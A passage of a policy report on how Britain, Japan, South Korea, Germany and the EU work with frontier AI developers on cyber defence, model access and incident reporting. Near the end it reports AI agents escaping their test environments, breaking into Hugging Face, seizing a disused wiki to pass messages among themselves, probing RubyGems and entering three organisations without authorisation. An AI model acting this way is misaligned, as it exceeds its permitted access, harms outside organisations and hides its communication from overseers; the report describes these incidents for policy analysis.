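But AISI lost access in late September even though it was just as skilled as it had been in August. Technical skill makes developers want to share their models, but it can't protect them from their home government if they do. AISI's skill may have helped end the dispute quickly, but so may British diplomacy or pressure from the companies, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Even a short interruption can matter, because AISI can miss its chance to test a model before release.

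Legislation would solve only part of the problem. In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", and Parliament could require a test before a developer sells a model in Britain. A developer that refused would then lose its British customers. However, if Washington forbade the test, the developer would probably delay the British release, and Britain's defenders would also have to wait for the model. The law would also have to specify whether AISI tests just the model or a complete agent with tools, passwords and network access. The July incidents involved complete agents, so a test of the model alone could easily have missed them. And a company forced to share a model could hand over only the legal minimum, without the engineers' help or the deeper access that AISI now gets through goodwill.

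## Japan: a council founded in law and Project YATA-Shield

Unlike Britain, Japan has a legal basis for a standing council in which the government and companies can share secret information about cyberattacks. The council falls under the country's cyber response law, whose main parts took effect on 1 October 2026. Parliament passed the law in May 2025, almost a year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and wrote it mainly for infrastructure operators and their suppliers. No AI developer is publicly known to have joined the council. The government deals with American developers mostly through separate contacts, as part of a package of measures called Project YATA-Shield.

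### The council under the cyber response law

The law is best known for letting police and the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, break into a server behind an attack and disable it before it does damage. These powers are now in effect, TV Asahi reported. The government also plans to start collecting and analysing communications data by autumn 2027. Critics fear this will violate the constitution's guarantee of the secrecy of communications.

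Article 45 covers the council, and a guide to the law by KDDI Research (2026), the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company, reproduces it in full. The prime minister and the heads of the relevant agencies are automatically members. The prime minister can add companies that use important computer systems, companies that supply computers or software, and anyone else she considers necessary, but only with their consent. This wording is broad enough to include an AI developer, and the article has no nationality requirement.

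Members take on several duties:

- Anyone who works on council business, or used to, must not leak or misuse the secrets they learn there.
- If the council asks a member for documents, opinions or explanations, the member must provide them unless it has a good reason to refuse.
- Members must handle shared information properly and act on the results of the council's discussions.

A member that hands over documents can say how it wants others to treat them. The other members must take its wishes into account, unless there is a special need to disregard them to prevent an attack. This rule is firmer than the voluntary labels in the American playbook, but it does not give the supplier a veto. Article 45 also has no liability shield like the one in the American act of 2015.

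Designated infrastructure operators must tell the government when they discover incidents such as an intrusion into an important system, whether or not they belong to the council. They must also register the products they use in such systems and their manufacturers' names. An operator that ignores an order to report faces a fine of up to 2 million yen. An AI developer would not take on these duties just by joining the council, but it would have to answer the council's questions.

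In return, members can receive government analysis that contains secrets, while operators, under another article, get only a version without them. The council does not share the communications data the government selects for analysis. However, officials have suggested that members might handle some information the state protects on economic security grounds. According to KDDI Research, several people argued in a December 2025 public consultation that participants would then need security clearances. This could make it harder for a foreign developer's staff to take part.

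### Why the prime minister wanted more security vendors

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for more members less than four weeks after the council began operating. A series of attacks had led to large data leaks from Japanese companies, and people worried that criminals would use the stolen data against them. On 26 October she told the cyber security minister, Toshiharu Furukawa, to encourage more security vendors to join so that the government could gather more information. She also told ministers to collect information quickly from victims in every industry they oversee, not only from critical infrastructure operators, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

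The request makes sense because only designated operators have a legal duty to report. A retailer or web company can suffer a serious attack without having to tell the council. Security vendors often see such attacks first, which is also why the American collaborative recruited them from the start. But a vendor's customers may not want it to share what it sees, and Article 45 does not say whether a confidentiality clause would be a good reason to refuse a request.

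Takaichi did not ask for AI developers. They would have different information from security vendors, because a developer can see how attackers use its model while they are still preparing an attack. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Security vendors would probably have seen only the resulting intrusions.

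The government has not named any AI developer, Japanese or foreign, as a member. A Japanese developer could still belong in another capacity. NTT, for example, trains language models but could qualify as an infrastructure operator because it runs telecoms networks. Its AI researchers would not necessarily attend the meetings.

Yuichiro Tamaki, who leads the opposition Democratic Party for the People, thinks the law may already be out of date. He argued on 27 October that attackers have an advantage over defenders because they can use AI without restrictions, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). He proposed a revised system called "Active Cyber Defence 2.0". His point about AI is reasonable, but four weeks of operation was too short to judge the law. The law also already lets the prime minister invite developers to the council, so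 bringing them in does not need an amendment.

### What Project YATA-Shield asks of government and industry

The government's response to Mythos Preview began well before the council existed. On 12 May 2026, Takaichi told Hisashi Matsumoto, then cyber security minister, to draw up measures as soon as possible (Jiji Press, *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). Six days later, the ministries adopted Project YATA-Shield at their first joint meeting on cyber risks from AI (Sakamaki, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*, 2026). YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror said to reflect things accurately.

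Project YATA-Shield aims to keep Japan secure as AI gets better at finding vulnerabilities. The health ministry (厚生労働省) summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, divides the measures into two groups. To find and fix flaws, the government wants closer ties with foreign governments and large technology companies, technical help from Japan's AI Safety Institute, and more use of capable AI in its own cyber defence. For government bodies and infrastructure operators, it plans warnings, training and stronger protection of official systems, with finance as the first sector to act.

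The National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates cyber policy from within the Cabinet Secretariat, leads the work. On 18 May it issued a warning to infrastructure operators together with the Cabinet Office's economic security officials, the National Police Agency, the Financial Services Agency and the ministries of communications, health, industry, transport and defence. The warning, 国家サイバー統括室's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), urges operators to use capable AI for defence and to prepare for a much faster flow of newly discovered flaws. The government asked software makers to look for flaws before releasing a product and to get patches to customers early.

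The project initially covered 15 infrastructure sectors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). In July the government adopted common security standards for 16 sectors, from power and water to ports and postal services. Until then it had defined the sectors without identifying every company in them. Shimizu and Ishikawa, two lawyers who reviewed the July decisions, explain that ministries will now have to name the operators they expect to act. This is useful because a ministry can hardly check whether a company has patched its systems before deciding that the company is covered.

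The government acted first on finance. On 12 May the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced a 36-member working group on the risks that Mythos posed to the financial system. Its members included large banks, internet banks and the Bank of Japan. Katayama, who met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day, said the group would bring together finance, the technology industry and policymakers, with input from the US government, according to *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). The group is closer to a cooperation table on frontier AI than the council is, though it covers only one sector.

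### Progress without figures

Project YATA-Shield became one of the government's two top cyber security priorities for the 2026 fiscal year. The government also promised to advance it in its AI plan of 14 July (Cabinet Office, 2026). On 31 July ministers heard a progress report at the government's cyber security headquarters. Takaichi mentioned the report in her remarks afterwards but did not say how many systems had been scanned or flaws fixed, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

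In October, she told ministers to bring forward AI-based checks of their own systems, using the AI Safety Institute's expertise. She also wanted the Information-technology Promotion Agency, the public body that houses the institute, to speed up a scheme in which elite security testers simulate attacks with the help of capable AI. Furukawa was to work out how others could adopt these methods.

Britain had by then published a total for its own pilots, but Japan has not published a comparable figure. Publishing a total would carry little risk, although a list of scanned systems would help an attacker choose targets.

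The institute has some experience measuring models' hacking skills. In one test of models' ability to develop attack code, the open model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to 日本時事新聞. These results do not show whether developers give the institute access to models before release, as they do for its British counterpart.

### How the government reaches American developers

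The National Cybersecurity Office began talking to the US government and companies such as Anthropic soon after the Mythos announcement in April. Japan had no comparable model to use instead. On 22 May, officials expected the government and Japanese companies to get access to Mythos within two weeks, under plans drawn up in the United States (Nation Thailand's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026)).

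The government gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense*, a summary of Japanese reporting. The government planned to use the model while working with software vendors, and was also talking to Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It has not published the terms of access, so the public does not know whether Anthropic may see or keep scan results.

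Access also depended on the US government. In June, a week after the promised two weeks had ended, the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to newer Anthropic models. It is unclear whether this disrupted any Japanese work.

The known channels differ in what they cover:

| Channel | Date | Developers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute | October 2025 | Anthropic | Develop evaluation methods and follow new trends in AI |
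| Contacts through the National Cybersecurity Office | From April 2026 | Anthropic; talks with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft | Access to Mythos and other cooperation on cyber defence |
| Governing-party hearing | 13 October 2026 | Anthropic | Brief politicians on AI-driven attacks |

The hearing took place at the first meeting of a new AI and digital policy group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used real examples to explain how attackers use AI and how the technology might develop. The group's head, Takuya Hirai, thought it extremely likely that attackers had used AI in the recent incidents in Japan. The party did not publish Clark's examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether he had evidence about those incidents.

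LDP members at the hearing asked for closer cooperation between Anthropic, the National Cybersecurity Office and the AI Safety Institute. The party can press the government to act, but the hearing did not commit the government or Anthropic to anything.

### Taira's claim about emergencies

Masaaki Taira, who heads the LDP's cyber security headquarters, has been more confident. He was Japan's first minister for cyber security and held the post when parliament passed the cyber response law. In May, after meeting a senior Anthropic official, he insisted that Japan's response to Mythos had to include large American technology companies (Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026)). By November he was claiming that the government could now work closely with American frontier AI companies if something happened, a claim that appeared in the headline of his interview with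 蔵前 and 伊藤 (2026), *【平将明･自民サイバー本部長に聞く（下）】何かあれば､政府は米フロンティアAI企業と緊密連携できるようになっている*.

The government does not appear to have published any agreement with a developer on emergencies. The closest published agreement is the October 2025 memorandum between Anthropic and the AI Safety Institute, which concerns evaluation and to which the National Cybersecurity Office was not a party. Anthropic signed it the week it opened its Tokyo office, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also met Takaichi. Taira's claim therefore probably rests on working relationships that officials built while negotiating access to Mythos.

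Such relationships can be enough in a crisis. When Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign in 2025, it blocked the attackers' accounts over ten days, notified victims and worked with the authorities. A developer that wants to keep its Japanese customers has good reason to respond when the government contacts it. Formal negotiations could also take months, and any agreement would need revision as models change.

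But an informal arrangement leaves questions open. Japan may need a developer to search its logs for a particular attacker, cut off an account or give a hospital damaged in an attack temporary access to a stronger model. Each request raises different problems of privacy and cost, and the staff on duty at night may not be people Taira has met. The US government could also object, as it did in September over British testing. A short written agreement could at least name the contacts and set response times, even if it could not override a US objection.

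Article 42 of the cyber response law gives officials another way to approach developers. Ministers can ask a supplier, including one abroad that serves customers in Japan, to fix a vulnerability that threatens an important infrastructure system. An AI company whose software runs in such a system might count as a supplier. But the article covers flaws in the supplier's own product, so it may not help if a criminal uses a model with no such flaws to attack somebody else's software, which is the main danger that Mythos raised.

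### The emergency package of November 2026

On 6 November the government adopted an emergency package and set aside about 10 billion yen for immediate needs. The package's four parts cover basic security measures that use AI, better collection and analysis of information, a more strategic response to attacks, and help for victims. In her speech on the package, published by the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi did not mention the council or access to frontier models.

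The package could still affect the council indirectly by giving its members earlier warnings, if officials quickly pass on what they learn. Takaichi wants news of attacks on designated infrastructure operators to reach the National Cybersecurity Office within hours if possible, and on the same day at the latest. She told Furukawa to consider amending the cyber response law so that the government can collect more information about attacks on Japan. She also asked for a study of ways to let the office detect suspicious traffic to private companies.

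Much of the visible work since then has helped organisations directly. On 27 November the National Cybersecurity Office launched an outreach team that approaches organisations it thinks attackers may target and checks their systems for weaknesses. The team is likely to have only a few dozen staff, 日本時事新聞 reported, so it will have to choose carefully whom to help. Developers could help it choose by reporting which Japanese organisations attackers have asked their models about, but the government has not announced any arrangement for this.

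## South Korea: agreements with American developers and a domestic alliance

South Korea, like Japan, had no model comparable to Mythos Preview in spring 2026. In response, the science ministry is signing agreements with American developers, one company at a time. It is also supporting a Korean AI model for cyber defence, and the domestic security industry has formed an alliance modelled on Anthropic's Project Glasswing. These domestic efforts became more urgent in June, when the US government cut Korea off from Anthropic's best models six days before the ministry signed a memorandum with the company.

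### What the Anthropic memorandum covers

The memorandum of 18 June followed a meeting in February between Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at an AI summit in India. The idea is therefore older than the Mythos announcement, which may explain why much of the memorandum concerns AI safety in general. The Electronic Times' *과기정통부-앤트로픽, AI 안전·사이버 보안 업무협약 체결* (2026) lists three main tasks:

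- Analyse how AI affects cyber attack and defence.
- Test how safe Anthropic's models are in Korean, and how easily people could misuse them. A safeguard that works in English may miss the same request in another language.
- Red-team AI agents, which means attacking them on purpose to find out how they fail.

Korea's AI Safety Institute will work with Anthropic on testing models and agents. According to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 앤트로픽과 'AI 안전' 협력 체결* (2026), the two sides also agreed to share expertise and threat information quickly and to look for "AI vulnerabilities" in particular industries, including finance. That term could mean weaknesses in the AI systems that a bank uses, or flaws that AI finds in the bank's ordinary software. Mythos made the second kind urgent, but the agreement could also cover the first.

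Neither account mentions pre-release access, a deadline for passing on findings or a right for Korea to hear about flaws before others. Korea seems to have secured little more than a general promise of quick information. Stronger wording might not have helped much, since even Britain's institute depends on developers' consent for early access. It is unclear whether Anthropic gives Korea's institute the same access.

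### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The ministry already had partnerships with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the chip maker NVIDIA. ZDNet Korea describes NVIDIA as the partner for infrastructure, OpenAI for frontier models and Google DeepMind for research. This suggests that the earlier agreements are mostly about technology and industry, and it is unclear what they require on security.

South Korea has a more practical link to the developers through the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), the public body that helps private companies deal with cyberattacks. KISA takes part in Project Glasswing and OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak. Having several partners protects Korea if one developer falls behind or changes its terms, but it gives much less protection against US government action because the developers are all American.

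### How Korea gained and lost access to Mythos

Korean organisations got access to Mythos through Glasswing, before the ministry had signed anything with Anthropic. They kept it for less than two weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | KISA, SK Telecom, Samsung Electronics and a few others get access |
| 12 June | A US export control bars foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Korean access ends |
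| 17 June | Anthropic opens its Seoul office |
| 18 June | The science ministry and Anthropic sign the memorandum |
| 26 June | The US Commerce Department allows approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the control |
| 1 July | The ministry and SK Telecom still don't know when Korean access will return |

On 30 June Anthropic said it was still discussing wider access for Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad, according to inews24's *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제* (2026). It is unclear when KISA and the companies regained access to Mythos. No public figure shows how many flaws they found while they had it, and a few days would hardly have been enough to scan a telecoms network and fix any problems.

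The Greek site Hashmag (2026) carried a report, based on unnamed sources, that the export control followed a dispute over SK Telecom's access, which arose because American officials were concerned about the company's ties to China. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a Semafor report that a group linked to China had obtained the model. Anthropic itself said the government believed there was a way around one of the safeguards. The SK Telecom story is thinly sourced, but it points to a weakness in Glasswing's design. If Washington distrusts one company that Anthropic has admitted, a public agency in the same country can also lose access.

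### The industry's own Glasswing

The Korea Information Security Industry Association (KISIA), which represents about 340 security companies, planned its alliance before the cut-off. In early June it gave the alliance the working name "K-Glasswing" and built it around a new AI Security Intelligence Council. Park Chan-am, head of the security company Stealien, chairs the council. KISIA wanted to start with whoever was ready and then connect security firms, AI companies, public bodies and the businesses that need protection.

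The Electronic Times' *보안업계 주도 한국판 '글래스윙' 이달 출범* (2026) explains how the alliance was meant to work. A business would ask for a check of its software or network. Stealien, Enki WhiteHat and S2W, Korean firms that specialise in finding weaknesses, would examine it, at first using the best publicly available foreign models. Security companies would then rank the flaws by severity and advise on repairs.

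The last part resembles the American Gold Eagle, but the Korean alliance doesn't have an exclusive model like the one Anthropic could offer Glasswing's partners. KISIA's testers use models that attackers can also buy, so their advantage has to come from skill and from the client's permission to look inside its systems. That advantage is still valuable to a company with no security team.

The government did not convene the alliance, so strictly speaking it is not a cooperation table. But it was meant to become part of a public-private system that several ministries were setting up to deal with vulnerabilities that AI finds. KISA was to work with the council and pass on technical trends and threat information from Glasswing and Daybreak. This could give small Korean firms some benefit from programmes they cannot join. How much KISA may pass on presumably depends on Anthropic's and OpenAI's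 terms. Neither developer is publicly known to belong to the alliance.

By 14 September the council had held one formal meeting, in June, with two more planned for the year. Asked whether this was too slow, KISIA's chairman, Kim Jin-soo, said that working groups had kept talking between meetings (김, 2026, *KISIA 회장 "한국, 보안 잘하는 나라...정부가 좋은 고객돼야"*). He expected the later meetings to report what the groups had done. The council's first aim is to share information about threats. It also wants to set up its own checks of Korean security products, which is sensible because those products run with broad permissions on customers' machines.

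A second group also calls itself a Korean Glasswing. The non-profit Project Plasma launched Project Canopy on 17 June to spread AI-based defence against vulnerabilities across society (김, 2026, *"AI발 보안 위협 대응"…K-글래스윙 '캐노피' 출범*). The security company Theori is one of the main firms behind it. Kim Jin-soo thinks several projects with different approaches work better than one. He has a point about finding flaws, because separate teams tend to find different ones, but he is less convincing about reporting them, because a small software maker gains nothing from hearing about the same flaw twice.

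### The Naver Cloud model

The science ministry's programme to build a Korean security model began as a competition for computing power. The winner would get 256 NVIDIA B200 chips for ten months to train a model on specialist security data. Korean companies and agencies could then use the model in their own tools, for instance to find vulnerabilities or respond to intrusions automatically, according to *LG CNS, '사이버보안 특화 AI' 도전장⋯SKT·네이버클라우드와 3파전?* (최, 2026).

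Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's leading search engine, formed a consortium with the technology company LG CNS on 26 August, the last day for applications. The consortium combined two of the country's best-known language models, Naver's HyperCLOVA X and LG's EXAONE. SK Telecom and the AI developer Upstage submitted the rival bid together. On 3 September the ministry chose Naver Cloud's consortium.

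ZDNet Korea's *보안 특화모델 참여 보안기업들 "역할 아직 분배 안해"* (2026) lists the domestic alliance's 32 members, which include Theori, S2W and other security firms, the Financial Security Institute, and several universities. Korea Aerospace Industries, the power-grid IT company KEPCO KDN, and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which operates the country's nuclear plants, represent future users. Their presence is one of the bid's strongest features, because a model for defending power plants needs testing by the people who run them.

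The security firms expect mainly to supply data. S2W will contribute intelligence about threats in Korea, and Wins Technet will provide records of attacks from its firewalls and other network equipment. Such data is hard to collect from public sources. But on the day of the award, the members had not divided the work, and one of them said it was waiting for Naver Cloud's plan.

KISIA had joined SK Telecom's losing bid in its own name so that members too small to be listed could contribute. Kim Jin-soo said in September that the association was looking for a way to help Naver Cloud instead. The competition had also divided the alliance's three designated testers, with S2W in the winning consortium and Enki WhiteHat in the losing one.

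Naver has committed 4,000 of its own chips, worth about 200 billion won, according to 장 (2026), in *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현…"AI 보안 주권 지킬 것"*. That is almost 16 times the number the ministry is lending, although the chips may not be of the same type. A review after five months, around February 2027, will decide whether the consortium keeps the government's chips for another five. In early December, the project is still in its first phase and has not produced a finished model for Korean defenders.

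### The National Intelligence Service

The National Intelligence Service (NIS), Korea's main spy agency, also handles much of the government's cyber security. It set up a centre for AI security in February 2025, more than a year before Mythos. In the first half of 2026 the NIS reviewed how about 290 public bodies use and protect AI. It then chose 17 of those that had asked for a security check and began red-teaming their systems, according to *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026).

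Two other NIS projects are closer to the work of a cooperation table. With the AI Safety Institute, the NIS is building a database of threats and a way to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The collaboration gives the institute access to intelligence about real attackers. The NIS also plans to extend its safety tests from language models to agents, and to post its findings on open-source models on the government's threat-sharing system.

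The other project is a trial of coordinated disclosure that the NIS runs with the science ministry. Eight public bodies and seven companies let well-meaning researchers probe their systems at any time if they follow set rules and report what they find. The results were due in November. If the trial works, the NIS wants to introduce the scheme in 2027, starting with ministries and infrastructure operators. AI makes such rules more useful, because researchers who can use it to scan a system in an afternoon still need permission.

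It is unclear whether the NIS is involved in the Naver Cloud model. The National Security Research Institute, which organised a large cyber conference with the NIS in September, supported the bid, according to *막오른 '보안 특화 AI' 경쟁⋯네이버클라우드·LG CNS vs SKT·업스테이지 '2파전'* (최, 2026). However, the institute is not among the members that ZDNet Korea named after the award. The NIS would be a valuable source of data on North Korean hackers, but if it took part, private members might worry about who else could see the data they supply.

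### Foreign models now or a Korean one later?

Foreign models are already available and very capable. A hospital that uses an American model to find its security flaws this winter is safer than one that waits until next summer for a Korean model. Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, told Nam that it would be extremely difficult to replace the leading global models through Korea's broader programme to develop national AI models. He would rather the country used its strength in chip manufacturing to remain a trusted partner, since no advanced model can run without semiconductors.

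Catching up is hard partly because the best models keep improving. One member of Naver's consortium described the goal as a "K-Mythos" matching Claude Mythos and OpenAI's specialised cyber models from the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 generations. OpenAI has since released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. If capabilities keep doubling every four months, the rate AISI estimated in April, the best models will improve more than fivefold during the ten months of Korean development. Lee Yong-jun, who teaches security at Far East University, told ZDNet Korea that he regretted the late start and feared the gap would widen.

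The June cut-off is the best argument for building a Korean model anyway. It took effect without warning and cut off KISA, a public agency of an American ally, along with everyone else. Naver argues that Korea needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. A nuclear operator may also prefer to run a model on its own computers rather than send details of its control systems to a foreign company. Lee Yong-jun also sees room for a Korean model to specialise in hackers backed by North Korea, China and Russia, and in the chip, energy and defence industries that they target.

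A national model would still depend partly on the United States, because the consortium is training it on NVIDIA's chips. But Washington can't switch off a finished model that runs on Korean machines, so this risk is much smaller than the one Korea faced in June. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wants the country to continue its international cooperation and also build its own capability. That seems right, provided nobody expects the Korean model to match the best American ones soon.

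The government has not decided how good the model needs to be. Kim Seung-joo, another professor at Korea University, wants it to decide whether its main aim is to put a home-grown model to use or to build security AI that can compete with the world's best, according to 박 (2026), in *K-시큐리티 살릴 보안 AI…'성능' 입증이 관건*. The answer should determine how reviewers judge the project in February. A rival to Mythos has to beat the newest American models, while a reserve for emergencies only has to be better than whatever Korean defenders could still use if Washington cut them off again. That may include open models they can already download.

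## Germany and the European Union: cooperation with developers that are also regulated

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand answers from American developers and fine them if they refuse, whereas South Korea's science ministry could only ask them for help. But the Commission also wants things that are hard to compel, such as early warnings about new capabilities and access to the best models for European defenders. Germany has opened an AI security institute for technical analysis, although one of the two agencies behind it also applies the EU's AI law.

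### A German institute with two hosts

Germany's National Security Council, a group of ministers and security chiefs under Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to found the institute in early June 2026. The institute is meant to pool the government's capacity to analyse the capabilities and risks of modern AI models, and to work with similar institutes abroad, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Until then, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cyber agency, had been responsible for this work.

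AISI Deutschland started work in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a "virtual" institute made up of parts of two existing agencies, as famesystems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) explains. These are the BSI, which handles cyber security, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecoms and energy networks. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together, according to the business site Invest in Berlin.

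Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institute* (2026), a position paper from Germany's digital industry association, had recommended a single lead ministry so that the institute could decide quickly. It also asked for a law that would exempt the institute from a rule that stops publicly funded bodies from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees, and that would give it access to classified material in the medium term. It also called for at least as much funding as the British institute gets. These requests are sensible because people who can test a frontier model can earn far more at a developer, and testers without clearance can't learn from intelligence about real attacks.

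It is unclear which developers the institute works with, or whether any gives it pre-release access. A new two-agency institute may need time to become as useful to developers as the British institute.

The institute's second host, the Bundesnetzagentur, also complicates its relations with developers. On 29 July the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was taking a key role in applying the EU's AI Act in Germany. LawAI, an AI law think tank, discusses a purely non-regulatory mandate for the institute, distinct from enforcement by the EU and by German market inspectors. This would make it easier for a developer's engineers to speak freely, but they would still want to know whether meeting notes could reach the inspectors, who may work for the same agency. The conflict is limited because the Commission, not the Bundesnetzagentur, enforces the rules for frontier models themselves.

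### Plattner's case against voluntary commitments

On 22 October the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, accused the leading AI companies of being lax about cyber security. She said their voluntary commitments were not enough and turbulent times lay ahead, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*. A month earlier, the heads of several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to do more on safety.

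Plattner wants technical regulation that would establish who owns an AI, what its task is and what it may do. The idea best suits AI agents, such as the unidentified ones that turned up in American bank accounts. Under such rules, an agent would presumably have to carry proof of its owner and its permissions, so that a bank could block an unknown agent or stop an authorised one from exceeding its instructions.

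Such rules would do little against criminals, who would not label their agents honestly. They could help more with agents that escape from a developer's tests, since the victim would know whom to call. But the developer would have to attach the label before the test, and the label would have to stay in place even if the agent tried to get around its restrictions.

Her remarks are awkward for the new institute because her agency supplies half of it. A developer might hesitate to show an unreleased model to an agency whose head has just criticised it in public. But public criticism need not end cooperation. Britain's institute published embarrassing results about Mythos 5 in August and tested leading models again in the autumn.

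### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. It adds stricter duties for the most advanced ones, which could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of human control and help with cyberattacks among these "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can therefore usually work out for itself whether the stricter rules apply, whereas the American testing scheme relies on a secret benchmark.

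Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and intrusion.

As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted such a reporting duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Under the EU's duty, developers regularly send information to a public authority, but mostly about failures involving their own models. A cooperation table also needs the authority to share information with developers, and Article 55 does not oblige the AI Office to do so.

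A voluntary code of practice turns these duties into more concrete steps and gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must report cyber security breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

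The AI Office also chairs a forum for signatories of the code. As at a cooperation table, a public authority brings together developers from several countries. But the forum exists mainly to help them apply the code consistently, rather than to exchange reports on current attacks or unpatched flaws.

### Enforcement powers since August 2026

The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before that date, sets out how it may investigate a developer. Together with the Act, it gives the Commission a range of options:

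| Step | What it means for the developer |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Formal talks, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding |
| Request for information | The developer must answer, and risks a fine if it ignores a repeated request or gives incomplete information |
| Evaluation of a model | The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to source code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) |
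| Interim measures | In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. During an evaluation, the Commission can tell the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

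The Commission has much stronger formal rights than Britain's institute, which sees only what developers agree to show it, but it needs skilled staff to use them. This spring only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and they have duties besides testing models. The EU plans to expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cyber security, but does not expect the new capacity to be ready before 2027.

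The Commission can hire independent experts in the meantime. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible but may rule out some of the best candidates, because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them.

### The incidents and the Commission's questions

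The first major test of these powers came from accidents inside the companies. In 2026 AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic left the environments they were working in and entered or used other people's systems. Outsiders often discovered these accidents.

| Incident | How the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | Yes |
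| OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages | Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May | Outside researchers described it on 11 September | None by 18 September |
| An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it | Unclear |

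OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information. It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had also tried to exploit security flaws.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, writes that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that it had not. Regnier's confirmation is probably the better evidence, since his office would know. He would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline. OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

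The Commission first used its new powers in late August. Its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that it had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they prevented people, or AI itself, from stealing a model
- how much access they gave outside evaluators, and what they did with outside safety recommendations
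- how they monitored a model's use after release

Not every developer received a request. Virkkunen explained in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had already had a very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. She did not name the companies in either group.

OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests covered security, including whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

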